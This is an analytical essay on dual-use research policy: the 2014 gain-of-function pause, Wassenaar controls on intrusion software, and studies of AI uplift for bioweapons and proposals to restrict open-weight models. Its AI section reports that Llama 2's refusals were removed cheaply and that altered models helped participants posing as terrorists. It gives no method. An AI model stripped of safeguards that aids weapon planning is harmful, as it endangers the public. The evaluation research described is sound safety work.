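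None of the three accidents came from a gain-of-function experiment. HHS explained that they had changed the government's estimate of how likely such accidents were, and so its view of whether the riskiest experiments were worth funding. That inference is reasonable. If well-funded federal laboratories can lose track of smallpox, others can lose track of an altered flu virus, and an airborne virus could do far more harm than a few tubes of anthrax. But the accidents were at least as good a reason to improve inventories and shipping checks in every high-security laboratory, which the pause did not do.

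The pause covered projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading between them through the air. SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. Officials chose these viruses because they spread by the respiratory route and could cause pandemics. They required existing work under government contracts to stop and asked scientists working on grants to stop voluntarily. The pause did not cover research that used only isolated genes or computer models. It also did not cover tests of natural viruses, unless the tests were likely to make the viruses more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could grant an exception in writing if the work was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

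This rule was more careful than a list of species because it was based on what an experiment was likely to produce. It still used two broad proxies. "Influenza" meant any influenza virus, including mild seasonal ones, and "mammals" included laboratory mice. The rule therefore covered an experiment that adapted a flu virus to make mice sicker, even though the resulting virus might be no more dangerous to people, or even less dangerous. It did not cover privately funded work or any other family of viruses.

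### Which projects stopped

NIH initially identified 18 projects that might be affected and wrote to the scientists in charge. The letters caused confusion about flu surveillance, which the government had not meant to stop. At a November meeting, recorded in NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014), NIH official Dennis Dixon told the board that everyone who had been sent a letter had since received a clarification, and that the number of affected projects was still changing. Mark Denison, a coronavirus researcher at Vanderbilt University, accepted that few laboratories were involved but said that the effect on each was large.

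Researchers on MERS had the strongest complaint. The disease was spreading in the Middle East, and scientists had no rodent in which to test drugs against it. Kanta Subbarao, a virologist at NIH, had helped develop a mouse model for SARS by creating a form of the virus that made mice sicker, and wanted to do the same for MERS. Subbarao told the board in October that the pause would stop that work, and she questioned whether this was wise during an outbreak (KBIA, 2014). Matthew Frieman of the University of Maryland called it "potentially the worst time" for such a pause.

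NIH responded fairly quickly. In November Dixon said that animal models for MERS and SARS might be exempted because they would help to develop treatments, and he knew of no other possible exceptions. In December Root (2014) reported in *NIH Resumes MERS, Flu Studies* that some MERS and flu projects could restart. When the pause ended three years later, the NIH director, Francis Collins, said that it had halted 21 projects and that NIH had made exceptions for ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. By his count, eleven projects received no exception, and he did not list any SARS models separately.

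Nearly half the halted projects therefore qualified as exceptions. Critics of the pause can reasonably take this as a sign that its wording was too broad, and defenders can reasonably take it as a sign that the exception clause worked. Some scientists lost months of work on MERS, but on these figures the pause disrupted much less research than the phrase "ban on gain-of-function research" suggests. The figures don't include proposals that scientists never submitted because they expected a refusal.

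### How large was the risk?

The two camps disagreed about the benefits, but far more about the chance of a catastrophe. A simple estimate of expected deaths multiplies the chance per year that a laboratory worker becomes infected, the chance that the infection starts a pandemic, and the number of people the pandemic would kill. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used past infection rates in high-security US laboratories to estimate between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory did this work. Fouchier replied in 2015 with figures based on the Rotterdam laboratory's own precautions, such as vaccinating staff, and concluded that such an accident would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

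Neither figure is easy to believe as it stands. The critics' upper limit assumes that the virus would kill about 60% of the people it infects, which is the rate among confirmed H5N1 cases, but doctors may have missed many mild cases. It also assumes that the virus would spread among people as it does among ferrets. Fouchier multiplied several small probabilities to get his figure, which is safe only if the precautions fail independently. A single mistaken belief can defeat several precautions at once, as when staff handle a live organism that they think is dead. Still, even the risk at the critics' lower limit would be hard to justify for an experiment with modest benefits, and this is their best argument.

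The best argument for the experiments is that they answered an important question, whether H5N1 could spread through the air between mammals. Some scientists had doubted that it ever could, and health officials had to decide how much to spend on preparing for it. *Risk assessment of a highly pathogenic H5N1 influenza virus from mink*, published in 2024, describes tests of a virus that had arisen outside the laboratory. In one experiment it spread through the air to two of four ferrets, and one of the two became so ill that the researchers had to euthanize it. The result supports Fouchier and Kawaoka's warning, but it also helps their critics, who can argue that testing natural viruses reveals the danger without anyone having to create a new virus.

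Mouse models for MERS should be debated separately from airborne bird flu. They offer a direct medical benefit, and the virus adapts to mice, not people. A rule that puts both in the same category will probably look either reckless or absurd, depending on which experiment the reader has in mind.

### The 2017 framework and the complaint that it was too narrow

HHS had expected the policy review to take 12 months, but it took 38. On 19 December 2017 NIH lifted the pause, and a new HHS framework replaced it. Grens writes in *Federal Ban Lifted on Studying Most Dangerous Pathogens* that Collins told reporters only a few places with the highest level of containment could do this kind of research.

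The framework replaced the funding pause with case-by-case review. It dropped the list of three virus groups and applied to any "potential pandemic pathogen", meaning one likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. If a project was reasonably likely to create, use or transfer a version with enhanced transmissibility or virulence, the funding agency had to refer it to a committee at HHS before funding it. The committee asked, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. Surveillance and vaccine development were generally exempt.

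The committee reviewed only three projects in its first five years. It approved two flu projects, one involving Kawaoka's laboratory and one involving Fouchier's. HHS did not announce the approvals, which became public in 2019 when *Science* reported them. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that the public could not see who had sat on the committee or how it had weighed the risks.

Other critics thought the main gap came earlier, because NIH decided which of its own grants to refer to the committee and could keep a project out of review by concluding that the virus did not meet the definition. The best-known dispute concerns a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that paid for research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China. In one experiment, mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. NIH had decided that the work needed no HHS review because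 nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect people. The viruses in that experiment were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source, but the decision shows the weakness of the definition, which required an agency to judge how dangerous a virus would be to people, often before anyone had the evidence.

Many virologists feared that a definition broad enough to cover every surprising result would also cover routine work on viruses that pose little danger, and that scientists might wait months for permission to study an outbreak. They had good reason to worry, because the 2014 pause had stopped the MERS projects. In 2023 the advisory board nevertheless recommended extending review to experiments that could turn a less dangerous pathogen into a potential pandemic one, and ending the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work. A new policy that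 widened the review was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month President Trump ordered officials to replace it.

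## Export controls on intrusion software, 2013 to 2021

Dutch officials had stretched an existing category of export controls when they demanded a licence for a flu manuscript. In December 2013, the Netherlands and 40 other countries agreed on a new category for software that breaks into computers, after researchers had caught governments using such software against their critics.

In April and May 2012, pro-democracy activists in Bahrain received e-mails about the unrest there, with attachments disguised as photographs. Bloomberg News shared some of the files with Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. According to Citizen Lab's *From Bahrain With Love* (2012), the researchers infected a test machine and recorded what the software did. It took screenshots, logged keystrokes, recorded Skype calls and collected passwords, and it sent data to an internet address owned by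 Bahrain's main telecommunications company. The machine's memory contained the word "finspy". FinSpy was part of FinFisher, a set of spying tools that the British company Gamma International marketed to governments.

The researchers worded this capability warning carefully. They wrote that they suspected FinSpy, set out the evidence and invited Gamma to explain if they were wrong. Leaked company files later supported their suspicion. The Intercept's *Leaked Files: German Spy Company Helped Bahrain Track Arab Spring Protesters* (2014) reported that the files included logs from the software's Bahraini administrators. Citizen Lab's *For Their Eyes Only* (2013) listed 36 countries where the group had found servers for controlling FinFisher. The list included Canada, Ethiopia and Turkmenistan, but a server's location does not prove that the local government is the customer.

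France and the United Kingdom both drew criticism for letting companies sell surveillance technology to authoritarian governments. Each eventually proposed an addition to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement (Maurer and Diamond 2015, *Data, Interrupted*).

### How export licences work

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. It had 41 members in 2013, including the United States, Russia and almost all of the European Union. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) explains that the arrangement replaced a Cold War committee through which Western countries had restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. Unlike members of that committee, Wassenaar members cannot veto each other's exports. Each country writes the agreed control lists into its own law and decides which sales to allow.

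*Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) points out that an export control is a requirement to get permission, not a ban. A company with a listed product first checks whether its government requires a licence for the destination, and then whether an exception applies. If none does, the company tells the government what it wants to send, to whom and for what purpose, and officials approve or refuse the sale.

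The controls also cover know-how, which export law calls "technology". *Deemed exports*, a guidance page from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the US controls, defines a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* add that an employer needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to that country. US citizens and permanent residents are exempt. A release can be as simple as a conversation, according to BIS's *Deemed exports transcript*, so a professor in New Hampshire can export know-how to India by explaining it to an Indian student.

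Security researchers had bad memories of export controls. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition, and the FBI spent three years investigating Phil Zimmermann for exporting PGP, the e-mail encryption program he had written, without a licence. In 1998 the Wassenaar members agreed on limits based on key length, a proxy for how hard a code is to break. The European Union dropped its internal controls two years later, and the United States then relaxed its own for the EU and several other countries. By then companies had built weakened "export-grade" encryption into their products. *Adding exploits to Wassenaar was a mistake if you care about security*, a 2015 essay by a researcher living in Switzerland, points out that remnants of this weakened encryption were still putting millions of systems at risk.

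### The text of December 2013

The members added two kinds of surveillance technology to the lists. One entry covered systems that monitor internet traffic on a national scale, but only those that performed every function on a detailed list. It drew few complaints; most were about the other entry, which covered "intrusion software".

Under the definition, a program counted as intrusion software if someone had built or altered it to escape the notice of monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to get past a device's protections. It also had to do at least one of two things:

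- extract data from the device, or change data on it
- alter the normal path of a program so that it runs instructions from outside

FinSpy fits this definition. So do most exploits, the short programs that researchers write to prove that a flaw is real.

The negotiators saw this problem and left intrusion software itself uncontrolled. According to Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, they wanted researchers and antivirus companies to still be free to exchange malware samples. They instead controlled the technology for developing intrusion software, and any system or software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with it. This makes sense for a product like FinFisher, because the government customer is mainly buying the system that infects and controls victims' computers.

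The definition of intrusion software works much less well for defenders. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, showed that ordinary protective software uses the same techniques as intrusion software. Detours, a Microsoft software library, changes the normal path of other programs so that engineers can monitor or repair them. BlackIce, an early firewall for home computers, altered Windows in much the same way to install itself. The text exempted a few kinds of tool, such as debuggers, but left many others covered. Defenders also depend on automation to find large numbers of flaws, and a tool that writes exploits automatically counts under the definition as a tool for generating intrusion software.

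Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, meaning software that sends people's data out of a computer without their informed permission. This definition was closer to what Citizen Lab had found in Bahrain, where the harm came from secretly collecting data and sending it away. It would probably have led to arguments over what counts as informed permission, but it would have excluded most exploits written to prove a flaw.

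### An ordinary vulnerability report

Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a program made by a company in Munich. The researcher sends the company a description of the flaw and an exploit that proves it by opening the calculator on a test machine. The researcher also sends notes explaining how the exploit gets past the machine's protections, why it works reliably and how to write variations.

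The notes may be the most useful part. Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, wrote in a public comment to BIS that without them, the company has to rediscover how the attack works and may end up with a fix that blocks one exploit but leaves the underlying weakness in place (Bratus, 2015).

BIS had answered almost exactly this question in guidance on its 2015 proposal, which Bratus quotes. The table compares its answers with the position after Wassenaar members changed the text in 2017.

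| What the researcher sends | Under the 2015 US proposal | Under the 2017 text |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the flaw and its cause | No licence | No licence |
| Exploit code | No licence | No licence |
| Unpublished notes on developing the exploit | Might need a licence | No licence if sent to get the flaw fixed |
| A tool specially designed to generate exploits | Licence | Still on the control list |

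A researcher could send a dangerous program freely but might need a licence to explain it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not control notes that the researcher sent on the understanding that they would become public, even though attackers could then read them. But a researcher who promised to keep the notes private, perhaps because power stations could not install a repair quickly, might need a licence.

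Many of Bratus's graduate students were foreign, and the group could do some of its work, such as testing equipment for electricity grids, only under confidentiality agreements. Under the rules on deemed exports, talking to the foreign students about unpublished ways of exploiting a device could also have required a licence.

### What the drafters intended

People who had worked on the text said researchers were never the target. Privacy International, a campaign group that wanted controls on surveillance exports, raised the concern with officials and technical experts involved in the negotiations. They replied that the words "specially designed" excluded products that were merely capable of helping an intruder, and that the controls would not cover exploits or vulnerability reports. Experts in the negotiations told the legal website Just Security much the same, and named FinFisher as an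 example of the intended target.

There is little reason to doubt that the drafters meant to leave research unrestricted, since they did not control malicious software itself. But a Just Security article argued that the wording failed to draw the line they intended, because an auditor testing a client's network also uses software to deliver and control an intrusion. Privacy International supported the aim but was unsure about commercial penetration-testing products, which companies use to find weak points by attacking their own systems. Under the Wassenaar system, each government's reading of the wording mattered more than the drafters' intent.

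### The US proposal of 2015

The US government read the 2013 Wassenaar controls on intrusion software broadly. On 20 May 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would require exporters to get a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions (*Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, Federal Register, 2015). BIS stated that the controls covered penetration-testing products, and that controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers and network-capable devices".

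BIS also planned to deny export licenses by default for any product with "rootkit" or "zero-day" capabilities. A rootkit hides inside a system and changes how it works, and a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. These terms were meant to identify offensive products, but Bratus replied that antivirus programs use rootkit techniques and that every newly discovered flaw is a zero-day to somebody.

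Transfers within a company would have needed licences too. Bratus quotes Iván Arce, a co-founder of a security company, on a multinational whose overseas branch wants to check 3,000 devices for a newly announced flaw. Headquarters has a testing tool but would have to wait days or weeks for permission to send it, while attackers could start immediately.

To its credit, BIS published a proposal and asked whether the rule would harm legitimate vulnerability research, although it did not have to consult the public on a rule of this kind. It received almost 300 comments. Many commenters said that the entries described the wrong products, that honest companies would face a heavy licensing burden, and that the control on technology could cripple research. Four members of Congress pointed out, in a letter quoted by SecurityWeek, that researchers often report flaws to shared e-mail addresses. Researchers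 can't know the nationality of everyone who will read the message, so they can't tell whether sending it counts as an export.

Security companies, which had a commercial interest in lighter rules, objected to the proposal, but so did independent academics and digital-rights groups. The Commerce Department withdrew it and later asked the other Wassenaar members to change the text.

### What happened and what people feared

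The US proposal never took effect, so the documented harms came from countries that had already adopted the 2013 text. The European Union had applied it since January 2015.

Grant Willcox, a student at Northumbria University in England, wrote a dissertation on ways to bypass EMET, a free Microsoft tool that protects Windows computers from attack. According to Threatpost, the published version lacked several pages on proof-of-concept exploits. The Register's *Export control laws force student to censor infosec research* (2015) reported that Willcox blamed both the Wassenaar Arrangement and the university's ethics board, so the controls may not have been the only cause. The controls probably did not require the cut, because the 2013 text did not cover exploits and exempted anything in the public domain, which would include a published dissertation. People seem to have found the rule hard to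 read and been more cautious than it required.

Later that year Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of Mobile Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Japan, citing the difficulty of getting export licences in time. The company's programme bought the flaws that contestants found and reported them to the software makers. Maurer and Diamond note that Zerodium, a broker whose clients include governments, then offered to buy the contestants' flaws. Zerodium had no commitment to getting flaws repaired, so the controls could have moved knowledge of them towards the spyware trade. But the offer does not show that any contestant sold to Zerodium, and Maurer and Diamond acknowledge that companies might have been lobbying for easier rules.

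Two zero-day dealers also reacted. The French company VUPEN announced that it would sell only to approved agencies in approved countries, although the text arguably did not cover its products. The American company Netragard stopped buying exploits, mainly because of the news that it had sold one to Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company. People who wanted to limit the trade might count both decisions as successes.

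Many of the most alarming claims were predictions. The essay from Switzerland warned that governments would threaten researchers with prosecution to make them hand over their discoveries, and that research would move to defence contractors. A researcher in Germany, writing on the blog RCE Security, feared the end of international bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws. These dangers were plausible, but in 2015 Threatpost described the dissertation as one of only a few publicly reported casualties. The true number could be higher, since a researcher's decision not to report a flaw leaves no record.

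### The exemptions of 2017

Changing the text required the consent of all 41 members. The US delegation tried in 2016 and won only minor changes. It tried again in 2017, with advisers from the security industry who included Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure who also figures in the 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models. In December 2017 the members agreed to three changes, which the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) sets out:

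- The controls on software and equipment now applied to "command and control" of intrusion software, where the old text had covered anything that operated or communicated with it.
- Software that only delivers updates authorised by a system's owner became exempt.
- The controls on technology no longer applied to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.

Vulnerability disclosure means identifying or reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, so that it can be fixed. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. Under these definitions, the researcher in Boston can send the notes to Munich without a licence, even with no plan to publish them.

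The exemptions work better than the short list of exempt tools in the 2013 text because they protect an activity. But two researchers who privately exchange methods of exploitation, with no particular flaw to repair, may still be sharing controlled technology. Hinck pointed out that the broad definition of intrusion software had not changed and might still cover legitimate security products used for other purposes.

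### The US rule of 2021

BIS published a new rule in October 2021, more than six years after its first attempt. The rule took effect on 7 March 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export controls on cybersecurity items revised*. It added entries for cybersecurity items to the US control list but created an exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that lets companies send them to most countries without applying for a licence.

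The exception depends on who will receive the product and what they will do with it. It does not cover embargoed countries such as Cuba and Iran. It also excludes most government customers in a longer list of countries that raise security concerns, such as Bahrain. It excludes private customers in places such as China, but banks, insurers and hospitals there can usually receive intrusion-software tools, and vulnerability disclosure is allowed. The restriction on private customers does not apply to deemed exports, so most foreign students and employees in the United States no longer present a problem.

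One condition, close to the original warning, bars an exporter from using the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product on a computer system without the owner's permission. A penetration tester and a secret police force may use the same techniques, but the tester has the owner's consent. The 2013 definition was meant to separate the two by features of the code, which are often the same.

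BIS estimated that the rule would produce 170 extra licence applications a year, at a total paperwork cost of $2,520. The cost estimate covers about half an hour to fill in each form, but not the time a company spends working out whether it needs a licence, which could be much longer. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) called the rule's licence exception "highly fact-specific" and thought it would help with only a narrow range of transactions. BIS, extrapolating from broad trade figures, expected the exception to cover about 1,010 shipments a year in the new categories, with only 50 needing a licence. Both views were forecasts, but even if DLA Piper was right, the rule was far narrower than the 2015 proposal.

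### Did the controls restrain spyware sales?

There is little evidence that the controls curbed sales to repressive governments in the early years. In February 2015 Hacking Team said it was the first company in its industry to comply with the new rules. That July intruders published its internal files, which showed clients in more than 20 countries, including Sudan and Uzbekistan. RCE Security's blog treated the sales to Sudan as a clear violation. But the EU controls had been in force for only six months, and a list of clients does not show that the sales came after the controls began. A better indication is that, as Hinck observed in 2018, reports of European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators had continued.

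The controls were weak partly because licensing left the decision to a government that might want the sale. Companies could also look for a more lenient government. Gamma opened an office in Switzerland in 2013 and applied for export licences there, but reportedly withdrew the applications later. Israel, home to several surveillance companies, is not a Wassenaar member. Its law automatically adopts Wassenaar's control lists, but it loosened its own licensing requirements in 2016.

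The controls did give prosecutors a law to enforce. In 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former FinFisher executives with selling surveillance software to Turkey without the licence that EU law had required since 2015. By then the business was insolvent. The case is the best evidence that the 2013 agreement eventually reached its intended target, but it took about a decade and concerned one company. In 2015 Maurer and Diamond had noted that governments knew very little about who was selling what to whom, and suggested starting by requiring exporters to notify governments of their sales. This would have burdened researchers less than licensing and made it easier to tell whether sales were falling.

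### Sanctions on named companies

Two weeks after BIS published the 2021 rule, the Commerce Department put two Israeli spyware companies, NSO Group and Candiru, on its Entity List. Anyone sending US goods, software or technology to a listed company needs a licence, and officials refuse licences for these two by default. In 2023 the department added Intellexa and Cytrox, two linked spyware suppliers with companies in several European countries. In March 2024 the Treasury froze any US assets of the Intellexa group's founder, an associate and five companies, and barred Americans from doing business with them.

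Restrictions on named companies do not need a definition of intrusion software. Officials identify a company, set out what its products have done and restrict dealings with it, so a researcher who reports a flaw to a vendor in another country is not affected. These restrictions also fit the kind of evidence that Citizen Lab produced in 2012, which concerned a particular product, its maker and its victims.

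Sanctions also miss a good deal. The Entity List restricts what Americans can supply to NSO Group, but not what NSO Group sells to other governments. Officials can act only after someone has identified a company, often after its software has harmed people, and the owners can start again under a new name. Governments can also lift sanctions, as the Treasury did in December 2025 for three people linked to Intellexa. Sanctions do not completely replace a licensing rule, which can in principle stop a sale by a company that nobody has heard of. But they show that the United States could act against the spyware trade without first deciding which parts of computer security research to control.

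## Studies of AI help with biological weapons and the proposals to restrict open models

Citizen Lab warned about a spying tool already in use against activists, but the researchers who warned that AI could help people make biological weapons had no such case to report. They tested models from 2022 and 2023 and drew conclusions about later ones. Others then cited their results to argue for restricting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

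### Three early studies

One of the first warnings came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company that uses AI to design medicines. Its software normally avoids molecules it predicts to be toxic, but for a conference run by a Swiss government laboratory, the company's researchers had it look for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 that met their threshold, including some known chemical weapons. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues described the exercise in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022).

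The exercise had no participants, control group or laboratory work. The 40,000 molecules were predictions, and nobody checked how many of the new ones would be poisonous or whether anyone could make them. The team did show that people who already have the software, data and training can easily turn a tool for avoiding poisons into one for finding them. The result has little bearing on germs or chatbots, yet *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites it to support a statement about biological misuse.

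In 2022 only specialists could use such software. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, published in April 2026 by the British policy institute GovAI, reports that AI agents can now carry out some biological design work on their own, so a wider range of people could use these tools and experts can test far more designs than before.

The next study, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), took place in a classroom at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Three groups of three or four people without scientific training each had an hour to question chatbots about how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses, among them the altered bird flu viruses that Fouchier and Kawaoka described in 2012, and outlined how scientists obtain such viruses.

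The exercise had no comparison group with only a search engine, and nobody did any laboratory work. The evidence was what the groups reported at the end of the hour. Soice and colleagues acknowledged that the work was "a qualitative classroom exercise" and wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. But they predicted in their abstract that once scientists had credibly identified viruses able to cause a pandemic, language models would make them "widely accessible", even to people with little or no laboratory training. An hour of questions cannot show what untrained people could do in a laboratory, and nobody tested that on a large scale until 2025.

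Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, studied open-weight models. They gave 17 people, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, two versions of Meta's Llama 2. One was the ordinary version. An outside developer had altered the other to remove its refusals, and the team had trained it further on virology papers. The participants posed as terrorists who wanted the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic. The team chose this virus because most people now have some immunity to it, so it is unlikely to spread.

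The ordinary model refused nearly every openly malicious request, while the altered one nearly always tried to help. After one to three hours, no participant had enough information to obtain the virus, though one came very close. The abstract made the stronger claim that the altered model gave some participants "nearly all key information needed to obtain the virus".

Participants used both models and could search the web, but no group used the web alone. The study could therefore measure how much the safeguards blocked, but not how much the models helped beyond what participants could find on the web. One of the researchers later acknowledged in an online discussion that the study did not show that the open models of the time significantly increased the risk.

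The strongest finding was that the developer who removed Llama 2's safeguards spent about $200, while training the model required an estimated $3 million to $6 million of computing. Llama 2 is long out of date, but the cost of removing safeguards matters more as models improve. GovAI now lists AI help with removing safeguards among the ways coding agents add to the risk.

### How the warnings reached Congress and the White House

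On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified before a US Senate subcommittee alongside the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell (transcript in Hendrix 2023). Amodei relied on Anthropic's own tests, in which biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours questioning its models. The company did not publish the data.

Amodei told the senators that current systems could fill in some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably". The main warning was an extrapolation to the systems expected in two to three years. In the passage quoted in Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, Amodei saw a substantial risk that those systems would "fill in all the missing pieces" if nobody added suitable safeguards.

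TRT World reported that Amodei had called this a "medium-term" risk. *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, in Indianapolis Business Journal, changed "two to three years" to "as little as two years". Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said the aim was to "use this hearing to write laws". In September, Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed requiring companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent oversight body. Biological weapons were only one of their reasons, and the licence would have covered models regardless of their use.

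That month, senators held a closed forum with technology executives. According to *The Washington Post*, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology told them that $800 and a few hours of work had been enough to remove Llama 2's safeguards and get instructions for a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that people could find such instructions on the internet. Both claims could be true, and neither man had a controlled study showing whether the model made any difference.

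By November 2023 the warnings had become part of the White House's case for regulation. Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions", as quoted in Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*. Two days earlier President Biden had signed an executive order on AI. The order called for safeguards against using AI to engineer dangerous biological materials and directed the Commerce Department to study whether open-weight models needed restrictions.

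### What the researchers and their allies proposed

Soice and colleagues recommended three measures of very different breadth. They wanted outside experts to test every new language model larger than GPT-3 before its public release. This proposal used model size as a proxy for danger, as governments soon did with computing power. They also wanted developers to leave the most dangerous virology papers out of training data, which they thought would affect less than 1% of the papers in PubMed, the main index of medical research. Finally, they wanted every company that sells custom-made DNA to screen its orders. Anyone building a virus from synthetic DNA would have to place such an order, whether they learned the method from a chatbot or a textbook.

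Gopal and colleagues proposed liability instead of a ban. A developer who released a model's weights, or failed to keep them secure, would be liable for any catastrophe above a set number of deaths or amount of damage, whoever caused it. Developers would have to carry insurance, and the premium would rise with the model's ability in biology. In principle, this is narrower than requiring a licence for all large models, since a model with no such ability would cost little to insure. Critics replied that the rule would work as a ban, because hardly anyone would give software away if they first had to insure against a pandemic.

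Others argued for keeping weights closed from the start. According to The Decoder, the geneticist Nikki Teran did so in response to one of the early studies. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that the risks were overstated and that regulation would leave a few corporations in control of AI. Meta had an interest in open models, and Anthropic, which keeps its weights closed, stood to gain from rules against them.

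Seger and colleagues made the most careful proposal in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, published through GovAI in 2023. They asked developers to assess each model and withhold its weights if the risks outweighed the benefits. They supported their claim about biological risk with the MIT exercise and *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), a paper by Jonas Sandbrink of Oxford University. Sandbrink did no experiments and left open whether chatbots taught dual-use topics better than search engines did.

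A critical essay, *Propaganda or Science*, traced every citation about biological risk in the GovAI paper. Apart from citations of background material and of statements by OpenAI and Anthropic, they all led back to a single experiment, the one-hour exercise in an MIT classroom. Kuran and Sunstein describe this kind of repetition.

The essay also exaggerated by describing the GovAI paper as an argument for banning powerful open models. Seger and colleagues had said they were not claiming that existing models were already too risky. Much of the debate since then has had the same flaw, with one side warning about future models and the other replying that present ones are harmless.

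### Marginal risk and the first controlled studies

The critics' main argument concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could do without it. *Propaganda or Science* divides this into two questions, whether a person could get the same information from a textbook or the internet, and whether a lack of information was what stopped them. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb, for example, is getting enriched uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would achieve little.

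The closed models that people can already use are another baseline for judging how much risk an open-weight model adds. If a closed model answers the same question when someone disguises the purpose, an open one adds less. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) focused on this added risk, which it called marginal risk, and concluded that existing research was not good enough to estimate it.

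Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express uplift as a ratio:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI.

A ratio of 1 means that the model makes no difference, and a ratio of 5 means that people succeed five times as often with it. The ratio is unstable when few people succeed without the model. If one person in 1,000 succeeds without it and three in 1,000 succeed with it, the ratio is 3, although the other 997 still fail. If nobody succeeds without the model, one success with it makes the ratio infinite. Policymakers therefore need the two success rates as well as the ratio.

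Two studies with internet-only comparison groups appeared in January 2024. Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They asked 36 people, in teams of three, to plan an attack over several weeks. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two chatbots. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. Teams with one chatbot scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly higher. Before RAND had these results, Gopal and colleagues cited a preliminary RAND report as agreeing with their own warning.

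OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. The study did not test quite the same thing as RAND's, because OpenAI's experts used a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards, while RAND's teams used public chatbots and faced refusals.

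These studies were much better evidence than the classroom exercise, but they did not prove that chatbots were safe, because a small study can easily miss a moderate effect. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in this field a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. They want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter, such as a fivefold increase. They say that to claim safety, researchers should then show that any effect lies below a limit set in advance. Neither study could settle the question by that standard.

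A simple calculation shows why supporters of restrictions were not reassured. If open models raised the chance of a pandemic by one in 1,000 each year, and that pandemic would kill 20 million people, the minimum toll that Soice and colleagues give for COVID-19, the models would cause an average of 20,000 deaths a year. No experiment with 100 people could detect such a small change in the chance of a rare event. But for the same reason, nobody can show that the increase is one in 1,000 rather than one in a million, which would mean an average of 20 deaths a year. The calculation also leaves out lives that open models might save through medical research.

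In July 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the study that Biden had ordered, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The NTIA judged open weights by their marginal risk. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting them at that time or to rule out restrictions in future. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with agreed thresholds and prepare to act if a model crossed one. That December, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) also concluded that the available studies did not support the popular fears, and called for analysis of every step from an idea to an attack.

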